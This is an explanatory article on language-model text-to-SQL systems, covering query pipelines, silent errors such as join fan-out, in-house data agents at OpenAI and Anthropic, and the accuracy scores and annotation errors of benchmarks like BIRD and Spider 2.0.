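# Text-to-SQL systems built on language models: accuracy, human checking and conflicting answers

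## How a question in plain language becomes a database query

Text-to-SQL means translating a question in ordinary language into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Someone types "What was revenue in September?", a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) writes a query, and a database runs it and returns a number. In a large organisation, the database is usually a data warehouse, which gathers the organisation's records in one place for analysis.

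The main users are people who need figures and cannot write SQL. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a survey of the field by Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), cites industry statistics that about two in three workers worldwide have access to business reporting tools, but only 21% feel confident working with data. The rest ask an analyst and wait. Analysts get stuck too. In a December 2025 talk, *AI Agents to Make Sense of Data at OpenAI*, Xu gave the example of a manager at the company who asks how many ChatGPT Pro users there are in Italy. The data scientist does not know which table to look in and asks an engineer, who does not know either. Getting the answer takes three searches through code, two meetings and five Slack threads.

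### A shop with two tables

A relational database keeps its records in tables. Each row is one record, and each column holds one kind of fact about every record. A small online shop might have a table of orders, `orders`:

| order_id | amount | status | ordered_at (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | 100 | paid | 2026-09-28 12:00 |
| O2 | 200 | paid | 2026-09-30 12:00 |
| O3 | 60 | cancelled | 2026-09-30 12:00 |
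| O4 | 150 | paid | 2026-10-01 02:00 |

and a table of refunds, `refunds`:

| order_id | amount | refunded_on |
|---|---|---|
| O2 | 20 | 2026-09-30 |
| O2 | 30 | 2026-10-05 |

A database's schema lists its tables and columns and describes how they connect. Here the tables connect through `order_id`, which appears in both and shows which order each refund belongs to.

This query answers "What was revenue in September?" for someone who counts paid orders by their UTC date:

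```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) AS revenue
FROM orders
WHERE status = 'paid'
  AND ordered_at >= '2026-09-01'
  AND ordered_at <  '2026-10-01';
```

`FROM` names the table. `WHERE` is a filter that keeps only the rows that meet its conditions. It removes O3 because the customer cancelled it, and O4 because it came in two hours after September ended. `SUM` is an aggregation that combines the remaining rows into one value, 100 + 200 = 300. Refunds don't affect the result because the query doesn't read their table.

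Other aggregations count rows or take averages, and `GROUP BY` produces one value per category. Summing `amount` over the whole `orders` table with `GROUP BY status` gives 450 for paid orders and 60 for cancelled ones.

A join combines rows from two tables that share a value:

```sql
SELECT orders.order_id, orders.amount, refunds.amount
FROM orders
JOIN refunds ON orders.order_id = refunds.order_id;
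```

This returns two rows, both for O2, one with the refund of 20 and one with the refund of 30. Each row includes the order's amount of 200, so summing the order amounts over the joined rows would count it twice.

Most test queries are about this simple. In *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?*, Li, Mimno and Jo (2026) collected 20,489 queries over 376 databases and found that the median query used two tables and one join. When they blanked out the names and values, about 600 templates covered 70% of the queries, and the two most common were a plain filter and a plain count. They conclude that templates could replace much of the free-form generation and would be cheaper and easier to audit. But their queries come from public test sets and from questions that an AI model wrote, so they may be tidier than what a finance department asks.

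### From rules to language models

Dave and colleagues define the task as a search. Given a question q and a schema S, the system looks for the query Q that its model rates most probable:

Q̂ = argmax Pr(Q | q, S)

In the shop example, "in September" has to become the two date conditions, and "revenue" has to become a sum over `amount` with a filter on `status`. Translating the date is nearly mechanical. But nothing in the schema links "revenue" to paid orders, and both tables have an `amount` column, so the model's most probable query can easily be wrong.

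Researchers have built programs that turn plain-language questions into database queries since the 1970s, when William Woods wrote one for lunar geology and Larry Harris one for business databases. The early systems relied on hand-written rules and templates. Each worked within one narrow subject and failed on an unfamiliar schema. Around 2017, neural networks began to learn the task from examples. Seq2SQL and SQLNet handled questions about a single table, SQLNet by filling the slots of a fixed query outline. Spider, a 2018 collection of questions over 200 databases with several tables each, led researchers to work on joins and on schemas that the model had not seen in training. Large language models then removed much of the need for special training. DIN-SQL (2023) got usable SQL out of GPT-4 with prompts alone, by splitting the job into smaller steps. Since 2025, many of the strongest systems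 have used reinforcement learning, which here rewards a model when its query returns the right result.

### The stages of a current system

In most current systems, a language model sits inside a larger program that feeds it information and acts on its output. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (Varadharajan, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system. Several of the researchers work at DevRev, whose software tracks support tickets and engineering issues, and they built the system for that kind of data. Suppose the shop has grown, and `orders` is now one of several hundred tables.

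The system first finds the relevant tables. One model, the orchestrator, reads a catalogue that lists each table's name, a one-line description and its most informative columns, then picks the tables the question is likely to need. For the September question, those are `orders` and perhaps `refunds`.

Next it retrieves notes on the tables it picked, which give each column's type, its permitted values and a description in English. DevRev's ticket table has hundreds of fields, so the system limits each field to one line to leave room for the rest. In the shop example, the notes would record that `status` can be "paid" or "cancelled" and that `ordered_at` is in UTC. Without the note on `status`, a model might leave out the status filter and return 360.

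A separate call to the model then receives the question, the notes, and a running list of rules from earlier mistakes, and writes a single SQL query.

Before the database runs the query, a cheaper model checks the draft for joins on the wrong column, the wrong level of detail and double counting, and ordinary code handles more mechanical problems. For example, the same date function has different names in Google's BigQuery and in Snowflake, another warehouse product.

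If the query fails, the system revises it according to the kind of failure. For example, if a draft uses a column `order_date` that does not exist, the database returns an error, the orchestrator fetches more of the schema, and the next draft uses `ordered_at`. Varadharajan and colleagues sort failures into more than 15 types. If a table or column is missing, the system returns to the catalogue. For any other type, it gives the model a specific repair instruction and the full history of failed attempts, so that the model does not repeat them.

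If a query succeeds, a model then compares the question with the SQL and the first few rows of the result. If someone asked how many tickets there are and the result is hundreds of ticket rows, the check rejects it. The check is deliberately lenient. The shop's mistaken 360 would probably pass, since it is one number of a sensible size.

The last stage is wording the answer. "Revenue in September was 300" is correct under one reading of the question, but doesn't show which one. Adding "counting paid orders by UTC date, before refunds" lets the reader notice if they meant something else.

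### One attempt or several

The simplest text-to-SQL system gives a language model the question and the schema, then runs the first query the model writes. A data agent is a language model that explores the database, writes and runs queries, and revises them before answering.

*LuthorSQL* (Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on 796 questions from BIRD, a public set of test questions over large, messy databases. It measured execution accuracy, the share of questions on which the system's query returns the same result as a query written by a person. A small model that ran on a single graphics processor scored 49% when it used its first query. The same model scored 59% when it generated up to 32 candidate queries at once and a second component chose among them. An agent running on Claude Opus 5.5, a much larger model from Anthropic, scored 77% and could run up to eight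 trial queries per question.

The agent's method accounts for only part of the 18-point gap between the last two figures. The models also differ enormously in size, and the small one scored zero on 126 questions because its format could not express the queries they required. The agent costs more, at about 2 cents a question, or over $70,000 a year for an organisation that asks ten thousand questions a day. Many questions do not need the agent. In a sample of 400, it answered 311 correctly, and the small model also answered 228 of those correctly.

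*SQLAgent* (2026) isolates the effect of repetition better because it varies the number of rounds within one system. When the system had explored the database beforehand and kept what it learned, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 25.8% by the fourth round. Without that knowledge, it levelled off at 14.1%. Models have improved a lot since, so the difference between the two results is more informative than the accuracy figures themselves. Extra rounds seem to help mainly when the system already knows something about the database.

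Agents also differ in how they divide up the work. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) tested agents on questions that often require data from several databases. GPT-5.5 typically wrote one large program that looked up the schemas, ran the queries and added up the results, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the same work into many small commands. Writing more code up front was cheaper. The three agents in the paper's main comparison had accuracies from 48% to 57%.

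### OpenAI's in-house agent

The best-documented data agent in daily use is one that OpenAI built for its own staff. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026), a company post from January, reports that the company's data platform held 70,000 datasets and over 600 petabytes (600 million gigabytes) of data, and had more than 3,500 internal users. By May, the platform had grown to 90,000 datasets and 1,500 petabytes, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Built Its Data Agent*, which draws on an interview with Emma Tang, OpenAI's head of data platform engineering. Both accounts rely on people who built the agent, and OpenAI sells the models it uses.

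At this scale the hard part is choosing the table. One employee complained of many similar tables, some of which include logged-out users while others do not. A model that sees only column names cannot tell such tables apart. The agent therefore draws on six layers of context:

1. Table usage: the schema, the record of which tables feed which, and the queries that people have run before. The team ranks old queries by trust. Those behind popular dashboards rank highest, and one-off explorations lowest.
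2. Descriptions by the people who know each table, covering its business meaning and known caveats.
3. Notes from code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads the programs that build the tables and records what each one contains, how fresh it is and when a similar table would be a better choice. It needs 5 to 10 minutes per table.
4. Company documents from Slack, Google Docs and Notion. When someone asked why usage of one feature had dipped in December, this layer let the agent trace the dip to a logging fault that began on 13 November.
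5. Memory, which stores corrections from earlier conversations. In one example the agent had been working for over 22 minutes on a question about daily users without memory. With memory it took 1 minute 22 seconds.
6. Live queries to the warehouse, for when the stored notes are missing or stale.

For the shop's question, the second and fourth layers would matter most. Someone decided whether revenue should subtract refunds, and a column list does not contain that decision.

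Once a day, a program merges the first three layers into one description per table and converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It converts each incoming question the same way, retrieves the closest table descriptions, and adds relevant documents and memories. The model then writes the SQL. Xu said in her talk that an agent without this kind of context once put the number of ChatGPT users at 5 million, when the real figure was 800 million.

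Xu also demonstrated the agent on a public dataset, asking which pairs of pickup and drop-off ZIP codes in New York had the least predictable taxi journeys, and when. The agent searched its notes, read the table's schema and wrote a query on journey times. The first results were not useful, so it adjusted the thresholds and reran the query several times. It then ranked the pairs by the ratio of a very slow trip (the 95th percentile) to a typical one (the median), and reported that weekday rush-hour mornings and late nights were worst. It included the SQL and a link to the raw results. For a follow-up question about 14 February, the agent reused the table it had already found.

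The system is fairly simple, with one model, no special training and about 13 tools. An earlier version had around 40 tools, and the model kept picking the wrong one. Detailed step-by-step instructions also made answers worse. Tang told VentureBeat that the agent's biggest behavioural flaw was overconfidence, as it would settle on a table and start the analysis too early. The team now prompts it to compare more sources first. OpenAI tests the agent against human-written queries but has published no figures for how much any of these changes helped. The agent works within each user's existing permissions.

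Data scientists were the first users, because they could tell when an answer was wrong. Finance, sales and product teams followed, and OpenAI estimates that the tool saves two to four hours per query. The company told VentureBeat that it had no plans to sell the tool, but on 10 September 2026 it launched a generalised version as the Data agent in its ChatGPT Work product. *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that nearly all of its product team and over two-thirds of its sales and marketing organisation use data agents to analyse company data themselves. Kerner (2026), in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark*, reported that the company checks the product's results against its own internal data tools and has published no accuracy figure.

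## How a query can run without error and return the wrong number

When the database rejects a query, the model can usually repair it from the error message. A silent error, where the query runs normally but returns a plausible wrong result, is harder to deal with. *TAHOE* (2026), which describes a way of teaching models from their past mistakes, notes that the database catches invalid SQL by itself, while catching a silent error requires a known correct answer or a person.

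Most wrong answers come from queries that run without error. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?*, ran open models on 1,534 BIRD questions and let them repair any query that failed. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, repair cut the number of failing queries from 116 to 24, but 672 answers were still wrong, and 640 of those came from queries that ran. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is an older and fairly small model, but a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, showed much the same pattern. In *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026), repair fixed all of its errors except timeouts and one undefined column, but did not help with queries that ran and returned the wrong data.

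### Wrong totals from the shop

The shop's September revenue was 300, counting paid orders by UTC date before refunds. The easiest way to get it wrong is to leave out the status filter:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) AS revenue
FROM orders
WHERE ordered_at >= '2026-09-01'
  AND ordered_at <  '2026-10-01';
```

This query returns 360 because it includes the cancelled order O3. It looks like a faithful translation of "What was revenue in September?" because the user never mentioned cancellations. In a bigger database, a model can also filter on the wrong column. *DRL* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes an insurance database with 168 tables and at least seven unrelated columns called `status`.

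Joins cause a different kind of error. Suppose the model brings in the refunds table, perhaps because the user mentioned refunds, and then adds up the order amounts:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount) AS revenue
FROM orders o
LEFT JOIN refunds r ON r.order_id = o.order_id
WHERE o.status = 'paid'
  AND o.ordered_at >= '2026-09-01'
  AND o.ordered_at <  '2026-10-01';
```

Here `o` and `r` are short names for the two tables. A `LEFT JOIN` keeps orders that have no refund, which a plain join would drop. The sum runs over these rows:

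| order | order amount | refund amount |
|---|---|---|
| O1 | 100 | null |
| O2 | 200 | 20 |
| O2 | 200 | 30 |

As before, O2 appears once for each refund, so the total is 500. A plain join would drop O1 and give 400. Database engineers call this duplication fan-out. It is easy to miss because each joined row is accurate. *Aggregation Consistency Errors in Semantic Layers and How to Avoid Them* (2023) gives an example in which a table holds one woman and one man, but after a join with two other tables there are six times as many rows for the woman.

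Now suppose the user wants revenue after refunds. The model keeps the same join and changes only the first line:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount - r.amount) AS net_revenue
```

The result is 350. A null marks a missing value, any subtraction involving a null gives a null, and `SUM` skips nulls. O1's row is 100 minus null, so it adds nothing to the total. The two O2 rows add 180 and 170.

The correct total is 250, which is the 300 in paid orders less the 50 refunded on O2. The query returns 350 because it counts O2's 200 twice and leaves out O1's 100. These errors partly cancel, so fixing only one can move the total further from 250. `COALESCE(r.amount, 0)` correctly replaces a missing refund with zero, but on its own it raises the total from 350 to 450. Someone who judged the change by the total might well undo it.

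The full repair adds up the refunds for each order before the join, so that each order matches at most one row:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount - COALESCE(r.refunded, 0)) AS net_revenue
FROM orders o
LEFT JOIN (
  SELECT order_id, SUM(amount) AS refunded
  FROM refunds
  GROUP BY order_id
) r ON r.order_id = o.order_id
WHERE o.status = 'paid'
  AND o.ordered_at >= '2026-09-01'
  AND o.ordered_at <  '2026-10-01';
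```

This returns 250. The technique is safe for sums, but averages need more care because the average of several averages is generally not the overall average.

A correct filter can also be in the wrong place. Suppose the shop wants to subtract only the refunds it paid by the end of September. The result should be 280, since only the refund of 20 counts. A model might go back to the simple join and add `AND r.refunded_on < '2026-10-01'` to the `WHERE` clause. O1 has no refund date, so the condition removes it, and the query returns 180 even if it handles the null properly. Filtering the refunds before the join keeps O1 and gives 280.

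### Correct SQL with the wrong table or rule

Suppose the customer cancelled O3 on 2 October, and an analyst had saved a copy of the orders table at the end of September under the name `orders_sept`. For a question about September, that table looks ideal:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount) AS revenue
FROM orders_sept
WHERE status = 'paid';
```

The query has the status filter and still returns 360, because the copy lists O3 as paid.

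Real warehouses fill up with such copies. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026), a Google project, generates test databases by simulating the events that leave them behind. In one simulation, a coffee shop starts recording customers' milk choices on its third day. The change leaves a frozen table of old transactions next to the live one, and the live table has no milk choice for the first two days. A count of oat-milk drinks over the fortnight from the live table would run without error but miss two days of sales. In another simulation, a copy of a company's bank transactions stops refreshing on day 18.

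A definition can become outdated in the same way. Say the shop's finance team decides that from 1 September revenue means revenue after refunds, but the note the agent reads still defines it as the sum of paid orders. The agent follows the note and returns 300, while finance reports 250.

These errors differ in what a person needs to know to find them. Anyone who knows SQL can find the faults that gave 500 and 350 from the query and the two tables, because no sensible definition of revenue gives those numbers. Reading the SQL isn't enough to find the old copy or the old rule, because the reader also has to know something about the shop. The missing status filter falls in between, because anyone can see the status column, but the reader has to know that the shop doesn't count cancelled orders.

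*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily agents get a rule like this wrong. The benchmark was built by staff at TextQL, which sells data agents, and simulates a food-delivery company with 235 tables. One task was to work out whether discount offers had paid off, separately for members and non-members. The database recorded membership both in contracts with start and end dates and in a billing history. When a member's card was declined, the benefits lasted seven more days and then stopped, but the contract still looked active for another two weeks, until the company cancelled it.

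Only three of the 47 tested combinations of model and effort setting published the right table. Twenty-four made the mistake of inferring membership from the contract dates. In the milder version of that mistake, the typical estimate of an offer's effect changed by only $8.60 per thousand messages, but one estimate changed by $3,610 and another switched between a gain and a loss.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI blame

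In June, Anthropic (2026) described how its staff query company data through Claude. Its data team attributes the "overwhelming majority" of wrong answers to three causes.

- **Ambiguous concepts.** The agent cannot tell which of many plausible fields matches the user's words. For "active users", it has to know which actions count as activity, whether to include fraudulent accounts and how far back to look. The team calls this by far the most common failure. Dave and colleagues likewise list "revenue", "active users" and "churn" as terms that models compute inconsistently when nobody supplies a definition.
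- **Stale information.** Tables and definitions keep changing, and the agent's notes fall behind. Accuracy on the team's own test questions fell from about 95% to about 65% within a month of launch, before the team made updating the notes part of every change to the data.
- **Failure to find the right source.** The correct information exists, but the agent does not get to it.

In an experiment that complicates the last cause, the team gave the agent search access to thousands of old queries and checked that it read them before each answer. Accuracy changed by less than one point. The old queries contained the answer to about 80% of the questions the agent got wrong, so the agent can read the right source and still fail to connect it to the question.

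OpenAI's list is quite different. Xu and colleagues name many-to-many joins, filter pushdown errors and unhandled nulls as common failures that can make a result wrong without raising an error. In a many-to-many join, several rows on each side match the same value, so fan-out happens in both directions. A pushdown error comes from applying a filter at the wrong stage, as in the query that returned 180.

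The lists are compatible because they cover different stages of the work. OpenAI's describes what can still go wrong after an analyst has picked the correct tables, and Anthropic's is mostly about picking them. Anthropic's further claim, that the SQL is trivial once the agent has matched a question to the right, current data, seems too strong. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, 90% of failures came from faulty plans or faulty code, and few came from the choice of data. Those questions combine several databases, so the computation is probably harder than in a routine business question, and Anthropic may be right about the routine ones. Anthropic, like OpenAI, sells the models that its agent runs on, but it concedes that it has no robust solution for wrong answers that look plausible and go unchallenged.

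### EntSQL: rules in company documents

*EntSQL* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether models can apply a company's rules when given them in writing. The researchers, most of them at Alibaba, selected the complicated questions from logs of real questions asked by business users. For each question, experts wrote a reference query, short notes on the rules it depends on, and a longer document that mixes those rules with related business material.

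The result is 1,066 questions in Chinese and English over 35 tables. About three-quarters concern treasury and finance, and the rest cover human resources, business management, and union and party affairs. For 96% of them, the question and schema do not contain enough information to write the query. The documents average a little over 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or perhaps 3,000 English words, which any current model can read at once.

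Each system answered the English questions three times, first with only the schema, then with the schema and the long document, and finally with the schema and the short notes. Seven of the systems were models that answered in a single call. The eighth was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could test and revise its queries. The scores are execution accuracy, in percent:

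| System | Schema only | With long document | With short notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 6.8 | 15.9 | 21.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.9 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| GLM 5.1 | 5.5 | 12.9 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.8 | 11.2 | 16.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 5.7 | 12.6 | 16.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9 | 13.3 | 15.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 9.9 | 12.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 10.6 |

The long document at least doubled most systems' scores, and the short notes, which contain exactly the rules needed, raised them further. Finding the relevant rule in a few pages is evidently part of the difficulty, but a comparison with human experts shows that it is not the largest part. On a sample of 212 questions, the experts got 33.5% right from the schema alone, 46.2% with the long document and 84.0% with the short notes. Claude Code got 6.1%, 14.6% and 20.3% on the same sample. This is further evidence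 that writing the SQL is not trivial even when the agent has the right information.

Liao and colleagues also sorted 982 failures by Qwen 3.6 Max according to the main fault in the SQL. Wrong filters, including missing conditions, extra conditions and conditions on the wrong column, made up 54.6%. The shop's 360 is an error of this type. Another 14.4% used the wrong scope, such as the wrong reporting period or organisational unit, and 10.0% aggregated wrongly. Invalid SQL was too rare to have its own category.

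The low scores call for caution, partly because all the questions come from a single company. On the finance questions, a third of the test, the eight systems averaged 0.1% accuracy even with the short notes. A score that low may reflect something besides business knowledge, perhaps the exact form of the expected output. Stronger models have also come out since, so the gap between agents and experts is probably smaller now.

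### Whether better models will be enough

There is a good case for waiting for better models. Models have become much better at writing SQL, and the top score on Spider 2.0-Snow, a public test on large databases, has risen from 23.8% to 96.7% since the test was released. A model needs no knowledge of the shop to avoid errors like the 500 and the 350, so these errors should become rare as models improve. Anthropic regularly deletes instructions that its newer models no longer need, and it warns that companies often build elaborate workarounds for weaknesses that the next model does not have.

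Better models also recover some business rules by themselves. In the membership task from Argo-Bench, the three successful runs came from Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol at their highest effort settings, and the same models failed at every lower setting. All three rebuilt membership from the billing history and checked the result against orders on which the company had applied a member benefit. Opus 5.5 sorted these orders by the number of days since the customer's last declined payment. Every order in the first seven days had a benefit and none did from the eighth day on, so it inferred the seven-day rule. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the same kind of mismatch at a lower setting but chose the wrong explanation for it.

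The argument against waiting for better models is that some facts, such as the shop's decision about refunds, are in no table. Even a perfect model that had only `orders` and `refunds` could calculate both 300 and 250 but would have no basis for choosing between them. The EntSQL experts solved a third of the questions with only the schema and 84% with a few lines of notes, so they lacked information more than skill. Anthropic reports a similar jump for its agent, which never scored above 21% on the company's test questions without written guidance and consistently scores above 95% with it.

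Another Argo-Bench task asked how many orders the company had turned away because kitchens were full. None of the 47 runs got it right. Claude Opus 5.5 found the code that the platform records for such refusals but chose to use the reason that restaurants enter when they decline an order. When the researchers added an explanation that the platform itself refuses these orders, 18 of the 47 runs passed. The researchers acknowledge that the original question was underspecified, but people in companies often ask underspecified questions.

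For SynthCorp, Zhang and colleagues kept a question only if every rule it depended on had left some trace in a table, a document or the data catalogue. Models that saw only the schema failed. Retrieving one document raised accuracy by 9 to 17 points, and letting the model search in several steps added another 12 to 20. The strongest agents matched the reference queries in up to 94% of runs on the standard questions, but they still made mistakes on harder questions that combined several business events. These results suggest that a good model can do well if the organisation has written down its rules and lets the model read them, but has to guess or ask when a rule isn't written down.

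Real warehouses may be harder than these tests. Argo-Bench's simulated company has no outdated tables and no conflicting figures. The consultants who helped design it called this the most significant difference from their customers' systems.

### The bill for a wrong query

A wrong query on a large data warehouse can also be expensive. Google's BigQuery charges a list price of $6.25 for each tebibyte (about 1.1 terabytes) a query reads, whether or not the answer is right. A query that leaves out the date filter may read years of orders to answer a question about one month.

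In Tomitsuka and colleagues' 9,869 graded runs, the agents read 986 tebibytes, which added $6,160 in warehouse charges to $14,502 in model fees. These charges removed much of the price advantage of cheap models. GPT-6 Luna cost 6 cents per task in model fees and 65 cents in warehouse charges, and 69% of its warehouse spending went on tasks where it scored below 5 out of 100. Its warehouse charges came to $8.47 per fully solved task, compared with $2.37 for Claude Opus 5.5.

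Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas (2026), in *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?*, turn the same idea into a formula. If one attempt costs C and succeeds with probability p, then on average it takes 1/p attempts to get a valid result:

expected cost per valid query = C / p

At 90 cents an attempt, a system that is right 90% of the time costs $1 per valid answer, and one that is right half the time costs $1.80. The gap widens as the data grows, because each attempt costs more. In tests, one standard query took 13.3 times as long on a dataset 100 times larger. These figures apply only if someone notices each wrong result and runs the question again. When an error is silent, nobody reruns the question, so the warehouse bill is lower but the wrong number stays in use.

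## Reading published accuracy scores

When a company announces that its text-to-SQL system is 80% accurate, the figure is nearly always execution accuracy on a public benchmark, a fixed set of questions, each with a database and a reference query. The figure is easy to misread. SQL experts who audited two of the best-known benchmarks found mistakes in more than half of the questions they checked, and some systems that score fairly well on one benchmark score close to zero on another.

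### How the marking works

A marking program runs the generated query and the reference query on the same database and compares the two results. Over N questions, execution accuracy (EX) is

EX = (1/N) × Σ 1[R(Q̂ᵢ) = R(Qᵢ)]

Here Q̂ᵢ is the generated query for question i, Qᵢ is the reference query, and R(Q) is the result of running Q. The bracket equals 1 if the results match and 0 if they don't.

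Suppose a benchmark had five questions about the shop:

| Question | Reference result | Generated result | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What was revenue in September? | 300 | 360 | 0 |
| 2. How many orders did customers cancel? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. How much has the shop refunded? | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 4. What was revenue in October? | 150 | 150 | 1 |
| 5. How many orders have had a refund? | 2 | 1 | 0 |

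Execution accuracy is 3/5, or 60%. In question 1 the model left out the status filter, so the mark of 0 is fair. It made the same mistake in question 4, but the result matched anyway because the only October order is paid. The reference query for question 5 is wrong because it counts the rows in `refunds`, where O2 appears twice, while the model correctly counted one order.

The wrong marks for questions 4 and 5 cancel out, so the system's score matches its true accuracy of three out of five. They would not cancel out for every system. A system that answered all five questions correctly would score 80%, and one that answered the first four correctly but copied the mistake in question 5 would score 100%.

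Marking programs also differ in how they treat columns, row order and empty results when deciding whether a result matches, and most allow only one reference query per question (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit*, 2026). A request for a list of customers could reasonably return IDs, names or both, but with one reference query only one of these matches.

BIRD's scoring program compares results as sets, so it ignores row order and duplicates. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, found two kinds of question that this comparison can score wrongly. If a question asks for the top five products in descending order, the program accepts the right products in the wrong order. If a question asks for any two papers by an author, it rejects a correct answer that picks a different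 two from the reference answer.

### What the benchmarks contain

| Benchmark | Size | Databases | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (2018) | about 10,000 questions | 200, mostly small | The question and the schema |
| BIRD (2023) | 12,751 questions | 95, with 33.4 GB of data in total | The question, the schema and usually a short note with the rule it needs |
| Spider 2.0-Snow (2024) | 547 questions | Snowflake databases, with 812 columns on average | The question, the schema and documentation |
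| BIRD-Interact (2025) | 600 tasks | Databases with a knowledge base | An ambiguous request and a simulated user who can answer questions |

The original Spider is now mostly of historical interest. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, already scored 86.6% on it, according to the project page for its successor, XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*.

BIRD is the benchmark that companies quote most. Its home page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, lists more than 37 subject areas, from blockchain to hockey. The databases keep the untidy values of the real data they came from.

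The short notes make BIRD considerably easier. In 2024 an IBM system called ExSL scored 67.86% with them and 57.13% without. In one note, the loans in question require an account of type "OWNER". In the shop, the equivalent would be a note that revenue counts only paid orders. Real users rarely attach such notes to their questions, so a BIRD score is closer to what a system can do after somebody has written down the rules and found the right one.

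Papers also quote scores on different parts of BIRD. The development set of 1,534 questions is public, and Mini-Dev is a selection of 500 from it. The official ranking uses a hidden test set, on which the BIRD team runs submitted systems. Distyl AI's 2024 system scored 67.21% on the development set and 71.83% on the hidden one, so comparing one system's development score with another's test score can be off by several points.

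Spider 2.0 is much closer to a company's data warehouse. Its databases come from real applications and often have more than 1,000 columns, and some questions need queries over 100 lines long. The main version, Spider 2.0-Snow, runs entirely on Snowflake. Spider 2.0-Lite spreads the same number of questions over BigQuery, Snowflake and SQLite, a small database engine that runs on a single computer. When XLANG Lab released the benchmark, GPT-4o solved 10.1% of the tasks and OpenAI's o1-preview 17.1%.

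In all of these benchmarks, the model gets a complete question and must return one answer. Some newer benchmarks leave out information that the model has to find. EntSQL puts the missing rules in company documents, and in BIRD-Interact the model has to get them from a simulated user. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo et al., 2026) tests models in two settings. In the first, the conversation follows a fixed protocol, and in the second, the model decides when to ask the user and when to explore the database. GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the tasks in the first setting and 17.00% in the second. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and current models would probably do much better, as they have on Spider 2.0.

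### The best scores in 2026

In June, Google announced that its Gemini-SQL2 system had scored 80.04% on BIRD. According to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*, Google put GPT-5.5 at about 72.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 70.9%. Both are general-purpose models, while Google built Gemini-SQL2 specifically for SQL, so the gap doesn't show that Google's general models are better.

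Google reported that the score ranked first, but BIRD has more than one ranking. For an earlier entry, Google Cloud said it chose the track for single trained models, which excludes systems that combine several models or add a component to rank candidate queries. The June result was probably in the same track.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Putting Task Expertise into RL* that the best score on the BIRD leaderboard was 82% as of 27 August. They wrote the post with Thinking Machines, which sells the training service they used. They also put GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 in the mid-80s, but their chart of those two models uses a corrected version of some BIRD questions, on which most systems score higher, so those scores are probably not comparable with the 82%.

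Progress on Spider 2.0-Snow has been much faster. At the end of May, an agent called Native mini led with 90.31%, and the best score has since reached 96.7%. Most of the leading entries are companies' own products. Snowflake, which hosts the test free of charge, also competes in it and scored 75.14% in May.

A score on this leaderboard measures a whole system, and the language model is only one part of it. Three entries on the May list used Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. XLANG Lab's own basic agent scored 25.78%, a commercial agent called Chat2DB scored 38.39%, and one built by the Chinese delivery company Meituan scored 61.43%. A buyer who knows which model a product uses therefore knows little about how accurate the product is.

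Scores on one benchmark are also a poor guide to scores on another. CHESS, a system from 2024, scored 66.69% on BIRD's hidden test set and 1.28% on Spider 2.0-Snow. DIN-SQL scored 55.90% on BIRD and, with a newer model, 0% on Spider 2.0-Snow. Both systems were designed when the standard tests had much smaller schemas. A current system's accuracy could drop in the same way when it moves from a public benchmark to a company's data warehouse.

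The 96.7% also needs some caution because XLANG Lab has published the correct results for all 547 questions so that teams can test themselves. It released the reference queries for only some of the questions and asked teams not to train on those queries. But a team can still repeatedly adjust its system and compare the output with the published results, which would fit the system to these questions even if the team didn't intend to cheat. BIRD's hidden test set makes this much harder.

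### Errors in the reference queries

The fault in question 5 of the shop example is an annotation error, a mistake in a benchmark's own question, background note or reference query. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) found such errors in 52.8% of the BIRD Mini-Dev questions and 62.8% of the Spider 2.0-Snow questions.

They sorted the errors into four types. A question can have more than one.

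| Type of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not do what the question asks | A date range stops at midnight at the start of its last day and misses the rest of that day | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the data or the schema | An event has several budget rows, and the query does not add them up | 152 | 44 |
| The query or note relies on wrong subject knowledge | A note equates grades 1 to 12 with "K-12", which includes kindergarten | 28 | 9 |
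| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could mean a column in either of two tables | 78 | 18 |
| Questions with at least one error | | 263 of 498 | 76 of 121 |

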